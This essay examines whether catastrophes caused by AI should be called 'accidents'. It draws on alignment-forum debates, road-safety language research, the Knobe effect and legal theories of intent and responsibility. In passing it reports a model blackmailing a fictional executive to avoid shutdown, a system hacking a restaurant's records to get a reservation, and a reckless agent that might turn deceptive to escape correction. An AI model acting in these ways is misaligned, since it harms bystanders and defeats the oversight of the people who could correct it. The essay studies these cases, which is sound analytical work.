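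Steven Byrnes, another alignment researcher, would not have accepted that compromise, because he thought negligent people caused accidents all the time. He told Krueger that he had reread the paragraph about responsibility many times and could not follow it. His example was a driver who shuts his eyes for twenty seconds on a dare and accidentally drives through the front door of an IKEA. People also naturally say that, with such negligence, an accident was bound to happen. President Carter's commission on the accident at Three Mile Island assigned plenty of blame, and Byrnes did not think anyone had taken the word "accident" in its name to mean that nobody was at fault.

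Olivier Coutu argued against the word "accident", citing the move away from it in road safety. He thought that a child who carelessly breaks a vase and says "it was an accident" is asking his parents not to blame him. Byrnes replied that the child is only saying he did not mean to do it, and that his parents can accept this and still blame him for not being more careful. Coutu then distinguished the adverb from the noun. He was happy to say that someone had "accidentally" locked himself out, but he thought that calling something "an accident" was a request for leniency, so he did not want people to use the term for sloppy AI safety.

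Both thought that "accident" means the harm was unintended, and that people deserve less blame for unintended harm than for the same harm done on purpose. By this point they had found that they disagreed over how much less. The *Model Penal Code* partly supports both of them. It treats recklessness as less culpable than purpose, so a speaker who truthfully says "accident" rules out the worst state of mind. But recklessness is still enough for a criminal conviction, so a listener who concludes from "accident" that nobody did anything wrong has made a mistake. Krueger's claim about the word is therefore a prediction that many listeners will make this mistake.

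Context probably affects how many people take "accident" to mean that no one is to blame. A listener who thinks of a plane crash will want to know what the manufacturer did wrong, but one who thinks of spilt milk probably won't look for anyone to blame. Rohin Shah, who thought "structural" excused people more than "accident" did, limited his defence of "accident" to the deployment of technologies and products, as with Boeing's crashes. He agreed that the word does convey a lack of blame elsewhere.

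### The search for a better word

Evan Murphy, a commenter who sided with Krueger, suggested calling the danger from misaligned AI "gross negligence" or "recklessness". Rob Bensinger objected that researchers who don't feel reckless might decide that a warning about "recklessness risk" is about somebody else. He also feared that people would argue about developers' psychology instead of looking at the properties of the AI.

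Bensinger's objection is a good argument against using "recklessness" as the name for a whole class of risks. Using that name would also mean prejudging every case, since a careful team might still build a system that goes badly wrong. But his objection is weaker once something has happened. A driver can be guilty of recklessness without having felt reckless, because the test is what he knew and did. For the same reason, a developer who wants to know whether she is being reckless should look at the warnings she has received and how she responded.

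Bensinger had a different complaint about "accident": it sounds minor. People break plates by accident, and destroying a universe is, as he put it, "something a bit worse than that". Murphy thought "catastrophic accident risk" would fix this. Another commenter on Krueger's post proposed "disaster", by analogy with car insurers who say "collision" and assign fault separately. But Bensinger pointed out that deliberately using AI to kill large numbers of people would also be a disaster. The word covers both intentional and unintentional harm, which he and Byrnes wanted to separate. Krueger thought this distinction was hardly ever useful, and that "unintentional" would usually express it better.

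### What lies between accident and misuse

Byrnes wanted the distinction because newcomers who hear that AI might kill everyone often assume that somebody must want it to. He found that they kept assuming this even after he had corrected them many times. He needed a short way to say that the people who switched the system on would be horrified by the result. Krueger preferred to spell this out. He thought that unless researchers also talk about incentives, listeners will imagine either a science-fiction machine that becomes conscious and turns on its makers or a dull problem of unreliable software.

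Bensinger thought the two categories were clearer if people also considered harms short of extinction. A global dictatorship run with obedient AI would be misuse. If a would-be dictator built an AI system to seize power, failed to align it and lost control, Bensinger would call this an accident, because what the dictator wanted makes no difference if he cannot get the system to do it. This is a sensible rule for an engineer, who would look for the same technical remedy whoever had built the system, but a prosecutor would still charge the man with attempting to overthrow the government. Krueger asked whether Bensinger's "intended" covered outcomes that the developers merely knew about or could have predicted, and told Byrnes that a known side effect is not an accident.

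Another commenter defended the categories by comparing AI to guns. An actor who fires a real gun that he mistook for a prop causes an accident, which better safety procedures might prevent. A school shooting is misuse, which calls for legislation and security. Deaths in war have a different kind of cause, and reducing them takes better relations between states. Krueger said that the distinction might help in some very limited contexts, but that AI was nothing like guns. He did not elaborate, though one difference is that an AI agent, unlike a gun, chooses the means to an end.

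The example that best supports Krueger came from Byrnes, his most persistent critic. In it, two countries at war each tell a powerful AI system to win. Both systems do what the generals want, which includes killing people on the other side, and between them they kill everyone. Byrnes would not call this an accident, because neither system did anything that its designers never wanted. But he was also reluctant to call it misuse, since neither country was necessarily a "bad actor". He therefore came to agree with what Krueger had called his main point, that accident and misuse do not make a good dichotomy for existential risk. He continued to use "accident" for any harm caused by an AI system that does what its designers never wanted, however reckless those designers were.

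### The case for saying "AI accidents"

Two other forum posts recommend the label that Krueger attacked. The earlier one, *An intervention to shape policy dialogue, communication, and AI research norms*, apparently dates from 2017 and begins with a complaint that the phrase "AI risk" was ambiguous. People used it for any danger from AI, but many organisations in the field also used it specifically for a catastrophic accident. A sceptic who cared about unreliable self-driving cars but not about superintelligence could therefore say he wasn't worried about "AI risk", which made the two camps look further apart than they were.

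The term "AI accidents" was meant to put failures of very different severity on one scale. A self-driving car crash would be near the bottom, along with the "flash crash" of 2010, when American share prices plunged and recovered within minutes. A household robot that cooks the cat when told to make dinner would be further up. A superintelligent system pursuing a badly designed objective would be at the top, with no upper limit on the damage. Sceptics and worriers could disagree about the top of the scale and still support the same research into the rest. Newcomers could move from familiar cases to frightening ones in small steps. An official who feared ridicule for mentioning human extinction in a meeting could ask about accidents in general, and the large ones would come up anyway.

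*An intervention to shape policy dialogue, communication, and AI research norms* also compares AI researchers with other engineers, who talk about car accidents and collapsing bridges rather than a vague "car risk" or "bridge risk". Engineers have a duty to prevent these events, so "accident" here implies a responsibility, whereas Krueger feared that the word would relieve them of one. The word need not sound minor either. In 2012 the philosopher Huw Price reported that Jaan Tallinn, an investor who has funded much work on AI safety, sometimes felt gloomy enough to rate an "AI accident" as a likelier cause of his own death than either heart disease or cancer.

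But the agreement the label produces may be shallow. A roboticist who signs a statement about preventing AI accidents may be thinking of a warehouse robot that drives into shelves. If campaigners then present her signature as support for research on superintelligence, she will have good reason to feel tricked. Her work and theirs belong together only if methods for preventing small accidents also help with very large ones, as Amodei and colleagues hoped in 2016, and the shared label is not evidence that they do.

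The later post, headed *Proposal*, appeared by May 2023 and suggests an analogy with heavy machinery. It imagines two conversations with a woman who assumes that anyone worried about AI must be worried about misuse. In the first, the other speaker talks about machines that kill everyone in pursuit of a goal, and she loses interest because she has nothing to compare this with. In the second, he says "accident risk", and she thinks of car crashes and industrial accidents and asks whether more laboratory testing would help. The post's guess is that she has about a 10% chance of looking into the subject after the first conversation and 30% after the second.

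*Proposal* compares AI development to running dangerous machinery, where people expect the operator to follow established methods of risk management. A factory owner can't satisfy a safety inspector by saying that his chief engineer has a brilliant plan, that he means well, or that workers in China might lose limbs too. AI developers in 2023 often relied on arguments like these, so the comparison would hold them to a higher standard than they were used to.

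Readers of *Proposal* raised several objections. One liked the idea but noted that "accident" suggests a departure from a safe default. If powerful AI does harm by default and only a narrow path avoids it, the comparison with machinery that usually works is too comforting. This reader would still use the word with the general public, as the best one most people have. Another thought the word described only the start of a catastrophe. Once a hostile system more powerful than humanity exists, the situation is more like a war, and an overconfident person may have started it deliberately in the hope of getting rich. A third pointed out that safety professionals distinguish a hazard from a risk. A hazard can be severe even if it is very unlikely to cause harm, and people who disagree about "accident risk" may be disagreeing about only one of the two.

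### How doctors and road-safety officials turned against the word

Specialists in injury prevention had been arguing about "accident" for decades. *What's in a name?* (Bijur, 1995) described the prevailing opinion in public health that the word suggests fate, chance and unpredictability, and so makes injuries harder to understand and prevent. Medical writers had increasingly replaced it with "injury", which implies nothing about cause, intention or predictability. The two words are not really interchangeable, since a car accident may injure nobody and a stabbing injures someone without being an accident.

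In 1997 the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration announced that it would stop using "accident" for car crashes because the word implies that nobody could have prevented them, according to The Nation's Health. In 2001 a British Medical Journal (BMJ) editorial by Ron Davis and Barry Pless announced that the journal's publishing group would no longer permit "accident" where writers meant "injury". In the BMJ's *NYPD joins in banning the A word*, Pless recalled that letters heavily criticised the editorial and many editors ignored it. The only strong allies he remembered were at the US Centers for Disease Control, until the New York Police Department unexpectedly dropped the word too.

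In a Mother Jones column, *"Accident" vs. "Crash"*, a critic of the campaigners asked for evidence. The columnist quoted people who said that "accident" takes blame away from the cause of a crash and removes the incentive to fix it, replied that these were just assertions, and doubted that the word had much effect on how people think about road safety.

Deborah Girasek, who studies injury prevention, commissioned a telephone survey of 943 randomly selected American adults to learn what "accident" meant to them. According to *How members of the public interpret the word accident* (1999), the word conveyed most strongly that the event was unintentional. People also took it to mean that the event was unpredictable, which was the only one of the experts' fears that the survey confirmed.

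That result partly supports both sides of the AI dispute. Byrnes was right about the main meaning of "accident", but ordinary listeners, like Krueger and Landsberg, also tend to take the word to imply that nobody could have predicted the event. That impression would benefit a developer who released a system after seeing it misbehave in tests.

People can think an event unpredictable and still think someone could have prevented it. Girasek (2023), in *Does Scientific Evidence Support a Ban on Using the Word "Accident"?*, reviewed eleven studies from seven countries, carried out between 1979 and 2012. All of them used the word "accident" in their questions, yet between 56% and 89% of respondents said that such events were preventable. Two of the studies tested "injury" in place of "accident", and the answers did not change. Girasek concluded that the campaign against the word rested "more upon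 conviction than evidence".

Those studies measured whether people thought an event was preventable. Krueger's claim is about blame, which is not quite the same, since someone might think a crash was preventable and still not hold the driver responsible.

### Experiments on crash reports

The best-known experiment on blame is an American study, *Does news coverage of traffic crashes affect perceived blame and preferred solutions?* (2019). Goddard, Ralph and colleagues randomly assigned 999 people to read one of three reports of an invented crash in which a driver killed a pedestrian. Readers then divided the blame, chose a punishment for the driver and rated ways of making roads safer.

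*From Victim-Blaming to Solutions* (2020), a summary of the research, reproduces the three texts. One imitates ordinary news coverage and reports a "fatal accident" in which a car struck a man "wearing dark clothing". Another calls the event a crash, says a driver struck the man, and leaves out the clothing. The third keeps most of those changes and adds that the man was the eighth pedestrian to die in the city that year, and that three had died on the same stretch of road, which has fast traffic and few streetlights.

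The text that focused on the driver reduced how much readers blamed the victim by 30%. The added information about other deaths directed readers' attention to the road and increased their support for pavements, crossings and lower speeds. But neither result isolates the effect of "accident", because Goddard and colleagues changed several other things as well as that word. The mention of dark clothing, which hints that the dead man was partly at fault, may well have influenced readers more.

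In *Language Matters* (2025), von Schneidemesser and Caviola repeated the experiment with 1,537 people in Germany. Their ordinary version has the headline "Unfall", the usual German word for an accident, and the other two have "Kollision".

| What readers thought | Ordinary report ("accident") | Report focused on the driver ("collision") | Same, with information about the road and other deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
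| Driver's share of the responsibility | 43.5% | 48.1% | 54.8% |
| Pedestrian's share | 48.9% | 44.4% | 33.2% |
| Other factors' share | 7.5% | 7.5% | 12.0% |
| Would give the driver no penalty | 22.2% | 18.1% | 11.5% |
| Would revoke the driver's licence | 29.8% | 35.8% | 49.0% |
| Would support redesigning the street | 66.9% | 69.9% | 72.6% |

The differences in the last row are small enough to be due to chance. The shifts in responsibility are too large for that, but here too much else changed along with the word, including the grammar of the sentences. The "collision" reports also still use compounds of "Unfall" ("accident") to mention the scene, and the questionnaire asked every reader who was responsible for the "accident". Von Schneidemesser and Caviola note that the German word has different associations from the English one, and that Girasek's research complicates the usual advice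 against "accident".

The German figures give a rough idea of how much the word could matter. Changing the headline, the verbs and the focus together moved 4.6 percentage points of responsibility to the driver. Unless some of those changes worked against one another, the word alone accounts for less. The same changes cut the pedestrian's share by about 9%, compared with 30% in the American experiment. The dark clothing may explain part of the gap, since the German report contained nothing similar. Grammar can also affect blame without the word "accident". Nautilus describes research in which people read accounts of a sexual assault and rated the victim as slightly more responsible when she was the subject of most of the sentences.

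The last column of the table is relevant to Shah's worry that a structural explanation excuses the people involved. Readers who learned about the dangerous road attributed more responsibility to the driver and to "other" factors, and less to the pedestrian. This test is also imperfect, because those readers were told that drivers often broke the speed limit there, and their version omitted a line saying that the driver had overlooked the man. But it shows that people can read about the causes behind a harm without excusing the person closest to it. A report on an AI failure could likewise describe the wider causes without excusing the company, by stating how often similar systems had failed that year and what the company knew when it released its own.

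None of these experiments tests Krueger's deepest worry, that the word "accident" would help developers excuse themselves. The participants were judging somebody else's crash, whereas the people who speak of "AI accidents" are often the ones who would cause them. Testing his worry would require finding out whether drivers who think of crashes as accidents drive less carefully, or whether engineers who classify a danger as an "accident" spend less time on it. Bensinger's prediction that engineers would shrug off "recklessness" is also untested.

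### Which disagreements are about words

Byrnes proposed a test of how much of the dispute was about wording. He asked Krueger whether he would still object to what he read if a browser extension replaced every "accident" with a longer phrase, an incident that the people who ran the AI's code did not specifically intend or want.

Krueger said he would, for two reasons. One was that people who say "accident" often reason as if they had said "unforeseeable", so the longer phrase would not match their argument. Byrnes found this reading of the word bizarre, but he accepted that some people share it and promised to add a few words of clarification in future. That seems the right outcome, given Girasek's survey. Writing "an accident that the company had reason to expect" takes little extra time and prevents the misunderstanding.

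The other reason was that the longer phrase still assumes one team runs one AI program. Krueger thought this left out many of the ways a catastrophe might happen, and changing the vocabulary would not fix that.

Byrnes and Krueger also disagreed about what the field should aim for. Byrnes had drawn a chart in which researchers might one day write a manual for building artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what human minds can do, without causing a catastrophe. Krueger called this an incredibly ambitious goal and thought more people should aim for something more modest. He objected that the chart separated the problem of following the manual from that of getting rival developers to cooperate, though Byrnes said he had not meant to suggest that following it would need no cooperation. Krueger also thought the world could decline to build dangerous systems more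 or less indefinitely. Byrnes doubted that anyone could put off AGI forever. He thought people might at best delay it for a while, and would then need the manual.

Krueger believed that an agreement never to build AGI would be easier to coordinate than one to wait until it was safe. This view has some merit, because inspectors enforcing a permanent ban would only have to establish whether anyone was building AGI. An agreement to wait would also require rival governments to agree on what counts as safe, and whichever of them was ahead would have a reason to set the standard low.

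## Is a catastrophe caused by a reckless AI agent an accident?

Krueger and Byrnes argued about what developers wanted and what they should have expected. An AI agent can also have expectations, at least in the sense that we can predict what it does by treating it as having them. If it registers a serious danger to other people and goes ahead because doing so gets a better result on its task, the catastrophe may be an accident on the developers' part but not on the agent's. The question should therefore be answered separately for the agent and the humans.

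### Three agents that choose the same method

Suppose an agent can do a job in two ways. The quick method earns it 10 points and the careful method earns it 8, and in each case the finished work is worth that many points to society. But the quick method also has a 5% chance of causing 1,000 points of harm to other people, which the agent's score leaves out.

- Careful method: 8 for the agent and 8 for society
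- Quick method: 10 for the agent, and 10 − (5% × 1,000) = −40 for society

An agent that knows the odds and ignores the harm takes the quick method, which gains it 2 points and leaves society 48 points worse off overall. It doesn't want anyone to get hurt, and it would have to care only slightly to behave better. If it counted other people's expected loss of 50 points at 4% of its true value, that would lower its score by 2 points, and the two methods would score the same. An agent that still prefers the quick method is therefore giving its own score more than 25 times as much weight as other people's losses.

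Now suppose the agent counts other people's losses in full but wrongly believes that the chance of harm is zero. It also compares 10 with 8 and takes the quick method, and society's expected loss is still 40. The agent would make the same choice if it estimated the chance of harm at anything below 0.2%.

A hostile agent might pick the quick method partly because of the harm. If faulty training left it with an objective that adds 100 points whenever the harm occurs, the method's 5% chance of harm raises its value from 10 points to 10 + (5% × 100), or 15.

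Nineteen times out of twenty nothing goes wrong, and an observer could not tell these agents apart. If a disaster did happen, the damage would look the same whichever agent caused it. But the agents respond differently when someone changes what they know or which options they have.

| Agent | Someone tells it that the risk is 5% | Someone offers it a harmless method worth 11 |
|---|---|---|
| Mistaken: thinks the risk is zero | Switches to the careful method (8 against −40) | Switches to the harmless method (11 against 10) |
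| Reckless: ignores the harm | Keeps the quick method (10 against 8) | Switches to the harmless method (11 against 10) |
| Hostile: gains from the harm | Keeps the quick method (15 against 8) | Keeps the quick method (15 against 11) |

A reckless agent already has the information that would correct a mistaken one, so better information won't fix its behavior. Its developers have to change what it pursues or remove its access to whatever it could damage.

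### Austin's donkeys

An accident is different from a mistake, though people often use the words interchangeably. The philosopher J. L. Austin illustrated the difference with two stories in a footnote to *A Plea for Excuses* (Austin, 1956–7). In both, you and a neighbour keep donkeys in the same field, and you decide to shoot yours. In the first, you shoot the donkey you think is yours, then discover that it is your neighbour's. In the second, you aim at your own donkey, but the animals move as you fire and you hit your neighbour's. Austin asks in each case whether you should tell your neighbour it was an accident or a mistake, and leaves the reader to answer.

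If you hit the animal you aimed at but were wrong about whose it was, most people would say you hit it "by mistake". "By accident" suits a case where something came between your aim and the result. An agent that deletes live tables because it takes them for empty copies has deleted them by mistake. If it orders the deletion of a scratch file, but another program has just given that file's name to a live table, it deletes the table by accident.

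The reckless agent calls for another version of the story, in which you can see your neighbour's donkey standing right behind yours and you fire anyway, knowing the bullet may pass through. You didn't confuse the two donkeys, and nothing unexpected happened to the bullet. If the chance was small, you could still say that you shot your neighbour's donkey by accident, though he would feel that you had left something out. If you had been sure that the bullet would go through, hardly anyone would call it an accident.

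Austin's usage allows an accident to be reckless. He notes that a person accused of murder may object that the killing was "only accidental if reckless". He treats this as an excuse, but he thinks few excuses clear anyone completely. The average one moves us "out of the fire into the frying pan", and someone who has broken a dish may have no better defence than clumsiness. On this view, a catastrophe could be an accident even if the agent disregarded other people, but calling it one would rule out only something worse than recklessness.

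He also warned that ordinary language isn't the last word on anything. It reflects a great deal of practical experience, but none with software that can describe a danger in its working notes and then proceed anyway.

### What people call intentional

Philosophers have long disagreed about whether someone can intentionally cause a side effect. Alfred Mele once held that it is always wrong to call a side effect intentional, while Michael Bratman thought it is sometimes right. Knobe (2003), in *Intentional action and side effects in ordinary language*, put the question to 78 people in a Manhattan park.

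In one story, a company's vice-president tells the chairman of the board that a new programme will raise profits and harm the environment. The chairman replies that he doesn't care at all about the environment and wants as much profit as possible. The programme goes ahead and harms the environment. Of the people who read this, 82% said the chairman had harmed the environment intentionally. Other people read the same story with "help" in place of "harm", and 77% of them said he had not helped the environment intentionally.

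The chairman is equally indifferent in both stories. Knobe found the same pattern when he asked 42 people about a lieutenant who sends his men up a hill without caring whether this puts them in the line of fire or takes them out of it. Across the two experiments, people gave the harmful character 4.8 points of blame out of 6 and the helpful one 1.4 points of praise. Mele withdrew his earlier view after reading a draft.

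Knobe's result has held up unusually well. *Many labs 2* (2018) repeated 28 well-known psychology experiments with 15,305 participants from 36 countries and territories, each of whom took part in only some of the experiments. Knobe's finding was one of just 15 that held. According to FORRT's *Intentional action and side effects in ordinary language*, an entry in a public record of replications, the gap between the harm and help stories was larger than in the original study, with an effect size of 1.75 compared with 1.45.

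Schmidt-Petri, Labarca-Pinto and Schröder (2026), in *Quantifying the Knobe effect*, used a random sample of 2,295 people in Germany and found an even larger gap, with 90.5% judging the harm intentional and 92.5% judging the help unintentional. The size of the gap varied with gender, migration background and whether someone was a manager, but not with personality. The effect may not be universal, since Rasouli Manesh, in *Examining the replicability of the knobe effect*, tried several scenarios on an Iranian sample and did not find it.

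The meaning of the effect is less certain. Knobe thinks that moral judgements shape how people use the word "intentionally". Fred Adams and Annie Steadman suggested that people use the word to express blame, whatever they think the chairman was trying to do. Knobe pointed out in a reply that Adams and Steadman accepted his findings about ordinary speech. Schmidt-Petri and colleagues doubt that any single explanation covers everyone.

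On either explanation, many people would probably be reluctant to call harm an accident if the agent foresaw and disregarded it. This is uncertain because the chairman is human, and because he knew that the damage would happen, which puts him higher on the legal scale than an agent running a 5% risk. *Playing the Blame Game with Robots* (Markus Kneer and Michael Stuart, 2021) tested a closer case, in which an AI system risks poisoning people by using a new fertiliser. Participants were willing to blame the system, mainly when they thought it had known about the risk.

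People more readily attribute knowledge to someone who has broken a norm than to someone who has followed one. In a meta-analysis, Maćkiewicz found this effect robust, though its size varied a lot between experiments. An investigator who reads an agent's log after a disaster may therefore be too quick to conclude that the agent knew what would happen. Investigators could guard against this by mixing the log with others from jobs that ended well, and asking reviewers what the agent knew before telling them which log came from the disaster.

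### Whether an AI system can intend anything

An engineer or a court may need a definition of intent that applies to a machine. Hal Ashton adapted some from the common law in *Definitions of Intent Suitable for Algorithms* (2022). An agent has direct intent if it acts in order to bring an outcome about. It has oblique intent if the outcome is a side effect that is almost certain to accompany the outcome it aims for. Ashton was concerned with offences like fraud, which depend on why someone did something. Without a definition of intent, nobody could instruct a trading program not to commit such an offence or establish afterwards that it had. Under his definitions, the reckless agent does not intend a harm that has a 5% chance of happening, but it would obliquely intend the harm if the chance were 99%.

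*The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024), by Francis Rhys Ward and colleagues, proposes a test of intent based on an agent's reasons. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if the outcome helped to make its choice attractive. One can check this by supposing that the alternative would have brought about the same outcome. If the careful method carried the same 5% chance of harm, the reckless agent would still value its chosen method at 10 and the careful one at 8, so the harm played no part in its choice. For the hostile agent, the value of the careful method would rise from 8 to 13, which shows that the harm was one of its reasons. The paper applies this definition to language models as well as to simpler agents. The definition requires information about how an agent's choices change, but no assumptions about consciousness.

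Their test also separates a side effect from a harm that the agent uses as a means. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a staged experiment in which a model tried to blackmail a fictional executive to avoid being shut down. The plan depended on the threat, so "accident" would be a very odd word for it, even though the model had no lasting goal of hurting anyone. CSIS places current cases like this in a grey area between unintentional harm and persistent harmful goals.

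In *The Law of AI Is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin start from the opposite assumption, that AI agents have no intentions. They argue that courts should hold the people and companies behind an AI system to objective standards, such as reasonable care. In the example, a court would need only to compare −40 with 8. It would not have to work out what the agent was "thinking", which is a considerable advantage when the evidence is a log of several million words.

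Ayres and Balkin are mainly concerned with who should be held responsible for the harm, so they disagree with Ward and colleagues less than it seems. An engineer deciding what to repair still needs to know whether the agent overlooked the danger or gave it no weight. No side in this debate would say that the reckless agent intended the harm.

### What Google DeepMind counts as knowing

Shah and colleagues need a test for what a system knew, because their distinction between misalignment and mistakes depends on it. They look for the reason behind the harmful output. If an AI system jokes about death without knowing that the user is at a funeral, the reason lies in the outside world and the joke is a mistake. An "intrinsic" reason is one the system could in principle have predicted, so it must be present in the system or its training. The system need not be able to put it into words. Researchers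 might find it with a probe, a small program trained to read the model's internal activity.

This test defines knowledge broadly. A program that rejects loan applicants from minorities counts as misaligned if part of the model adjusts scores for group membership. The researchers also describe a share-trading system whose training rewarded profits and penalised insider dealing only when someone detected it. Such training might select a system that "honestly believes" its trades are legitimate, perhaps because it forgets the fraud, and they class that as misalignment too.

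The agent that wrongly thinks the quick method is safe may be mistaken or misaligned, depending on where its false belief came from. It has made a mistake if nobody gave it the relevant fact, but it is misaligned if training rewarded it for believing what was convenient, even though it foresees no harm when it acts. This distinction suits the paper's purpose, because Shah and colleagues group risks by remedy and say that their groups overlap. But it makes their "misalignment" much broader than recklessness, which requires the agent to be aware of the danger when it chooses.

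The researchers consider it fairly implausible that a mistake alone could cause severe harm, because developers can keep AI systems away from decisions with extreme stakes or use "shields" that check each action before it takes effect. They make exceptions for military systems that competition pushes into use too early and for scientific research that produces something dangerous without the AI system detecting it. If they are right, the kind of agent whose harms best fit the word "accident" is one of the less likely causes of a catastrophe.

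Anca Dragan, a co-author of the paper who works on safety at Google DeepMind, drew a similar distinction in a talk, *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment* (Dragan 2024). She used "accidents" for bad outcomes that an AI system causes "not on purpose", and "optimized misalignment" for a capable system's pursuit of the wrong goal. She illustrated how her worries had changed with the example of a robot that has to tidy a room containing a house of cards. In 2015 she feared that the robot would not know that people cared about the cards. A modern language model would know, but she now worries that it might knock them down anyway, because developers have no reliable way to make a model pursue what it knows people want.

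She also described a user who asks an AI system to book a table at a full restaurant. The system hacks the restaurant's records and replaces another diner's name with the user's. The user sees the reservation and gives it a thumbs up, which rewards the system for behaving this way. The feedback doesn't include the other diner's loss, just as the quick agent's score doesn't include the 1,000.

Dragan thinks a system is more dangerous if it knows that people would object to what it is doing. A system that believes people want what it is doing has no reason to hide it, so they will have plenty of chances to correct it. One that knows they would object can continue on a large scale only by concealing its actions or stopping people from interfering. An agent that starts out merely reckless may therefore have reason to become deceptive if its harm takes weeks to build up.

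But it can be hard to say what a model knows. In her talk, Dragan described asking a model whether it would make people only think they were happy if improving their lives were too costly. When she asked it to explain its answer, it said no, because the happiness would be fake, but when she asked for only a yes or no, it said yes. An agent might likewise recognise a danger under one set of instructions and miss it under another, and both logs would be genuine.

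### Developers who received a warning

Suppose the developer of the reckless agent tests it on ten jobs before selling it. If each job has a 5% chance of causing harm, there is a 60% chance that all ten tests go well. The developer would need 59 tests to have a 95% chance of seeing the harm at least once. Stopping at ten may be negligent if a reasonable developer would have kept testing, given a possible loss of 1,000. But the developer isn't reckless, because it doesn't know about the risk.

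Then a tester runs sixty more jobs, sees the agent do the harm in three of them, and sends a report to the head of product. Her level of fault depends on what she does with it:

- She reads it and launches anyway, because a competitor is about to. She is reckless, unless she has a good enough reason for taking the risk.
- She has engineers add a step in which a human approves dangerous actions. They test it thoroughly, and it later fails in a way that nobody had any reason to expect. She may not be at fault at all.
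- The report sits unopened among two hundred others. She is probably negligent, but if she guessed what it said and avoided it for that reason, the *Model Penal Code* may treat her as knowing.

Whether a developer who ignored a warning was reckless therefore depends partly on how specific the warning was. Published examples of reward hacking would make a developer who took no precautions look careless, but proving recklessness would usually require something closer to the tester's report, a warning about the particular agent and the particular harm.

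If customers use the agent for 100 jobs, the chance that it does the harm at least once is 99.4%. It still seems better to treat the head of product as reckless about each job, and to count the jobs, than to say that she caused the harm knowingly. Her practical certainty that somebody will suffer sounds like the Code's definition of knowledge, but a construction company that puts up enough skyscrapers can be practically certain that a worker will die on one of them, and few people would say that it had killed him knowingly. She could hardly claim afterwards, though, that the harm was unexpected.

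Catastrophes are harder to catch in testing than smaller, more frequent harms. A 0.005% chance of a harm of 1,000,000 has the same expected harm as a certain harm of 50, but a developer would need about 60,000 tests to have a 95% chance of seeing the larger harm. However, the developer can see the agent's preference for quick methods in almost every test. If an agent repeatedly ignores small dangers, that gives some warning that it may ignore large ones too, even if it has never hurt anybody.

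Austin distinguishes justifying an action, which means accepting responsibility but denying that it was wrong, from excusing it, which means admitting that it was bad but denying full responsibility. If the quick method were worth 70 to society instead of 10, the launch would have an expected value of 20, against 8 for the careful method, and the head of product could try to justify it as a surgeon justifies a risky operation. "It was an accident" is normally an excuse. H. L. A. Hart, in *Determinism and Freedom*, lists accident and mistake with duress and insanity among the conditions that exclude or reduce responsibility for serious crimes. A manager who weighed the risk and accepted it has to rely on her justification, and if that fails, she can't excuse the catastrophe as an accident.

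Knowledge can also be divided among a company's employees. The tester knows about the 5%, the sales team knows about the 100 jobs, and perhaps nobody has multiplied the two. Many outsiders would probably still say that the company knew, even if no single employee did. Michael and Szigeti, in *The Group Knobe Effect*, adapted Knobe's experiment to groups and found that people intuitively attribute agency and responsibility to groups.

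### The responsibility gap

Andreas Matthias argued in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004) that learning machines could cause harm for which nobody was responsible. He held that people are responsible for what a machine does only if they have enough knowledge of it and control over it. A machine that keeps learning after it leaves the factory changes its own behaviour, so neither its maker nor its operator can in principle predict what it will do. It would be unfair to blame them for what it does, and the machine itself cannot be blamed. Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines, which he did not think realistic, or accept that the usual ways of assigning responsibility will sometimes fail. Robert Sparrow made a similar argument about autonomous weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007), concluding that neither the programmer, the commanding officer nor the machine could fairly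 be held responsible for a war crime.

A common reply is that people can be responsible for creating a risk without predicting exactly what will come of it. *J L Austin on excuses* gives the example of a man who digs a trench across a road so that rainwater will reach his geraniums. He is responsible for any accident that follows, even if he never intended or imagined it. The developer of the reckless agent is in a similar position, because it can't predict which of 1,000 jobs will go wrong but can expect about fifty to.

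Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci accepted that there are gaps, but argued in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (2021) that the term "responsibility gap" covers four problems. There may be nobody to blame, nobody who can explain what happened, no official who has to answer to the public, or nobody who feels obliged to prevent the next case. Better records might solve the second problem without making anyone guilty. Daniel Tigard denied in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021) that technology opens a gap at all, because he thinks the ordinary ways of holding someone responsible are flexible enough to handle these cases.

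Matthias's argument is strongest when careful people build a new kind of agent and test it well, but the agent knowingly sacrifices someone else's interests in a situation its builders had no reason to foresee. The agent chose badly but cannot feel guilt or serve a sentence, and the humans did nothing wrong. A court could still make the company pay, but the victims might also want an apology from someone who was at fault.

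When the developer has ignored a specific warning, there is no such responsibility gap, but people may act as if there were. In Kneer and Stuart's experiment, the more sophisticated the AI system was, the more blame participants seemed to shift to it from its human user. Describing an agent as reckless could therefore help the people behind it escape notice, much as a human operator can absorb the blame for an automated car. Anyone who describes the agent this way also has to describe the humans involved.

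### Where "accident" fits

The table crosses the agent's state with the level of fault of the people responsible for it. "Knowing" in the last column covers both people who wanted the harm and people who were practically certain it would happen.

| | Humans not at fault | Humans negligent | Humans reckless | Humans knowing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent does not foresee the harm** | Fits fully | Fits, if the speaker adds that it was preventable | True that nobody wanted it, but misleading | Does not fit |
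| **Agent foresees the harm and proceeds** | Fits the humans' part only | Fits the humans' part, if the speaker adds that it was preventable | Misleading about both | Does not fit |
| **Agent aims at the harm** | Fits how the agent came to exist, not what it did | Fits how the agent came to exist, if the speaker adds the carelessness | Misleading about both | Does not fit |

If "accident" meant only that no human wanted the harm, it would apply to all nine cells in the first three columns and wouldn't distinguish between them. The last column also includes cases that aren't misuse, such as a company that is sure its agent will hurt people and regrets it. That company is not having an accident, but it is not using AI in order to do harm either.

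A reckless AI agent belongs in the middle row, and there is a good case for calling even a disaster it causes an accident. Nobody, including the agent, wanted the harm. The agent's apparent disregard for others comes from a term missing from its objective, the same defect that makes the 2016 cleaning robot break a vase. The agent can predict the damage better than the robot could, but the remedy in both cases is to fix the design. Calling the disaster an accident keeps attention on that design and discourages people from imagining a malevolent machine. The usage also has precedent, since Austin and Kagan both applied the word to reckless harm and Leveson's definition allows for harm that somebody expected.

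Someone who rejects the word "accident" can point out that the agent carried out its plan as intended, knowing it had a 5% chance of causing harm. If a human employee had knowingly taken the same risk, his employer would not simply tell the victims that he had hurt them by accident. Calling the event an accident may also lead an investigator to the wrong fix, because he may look for a fact the agent was missing when it already had all the relevant facts.

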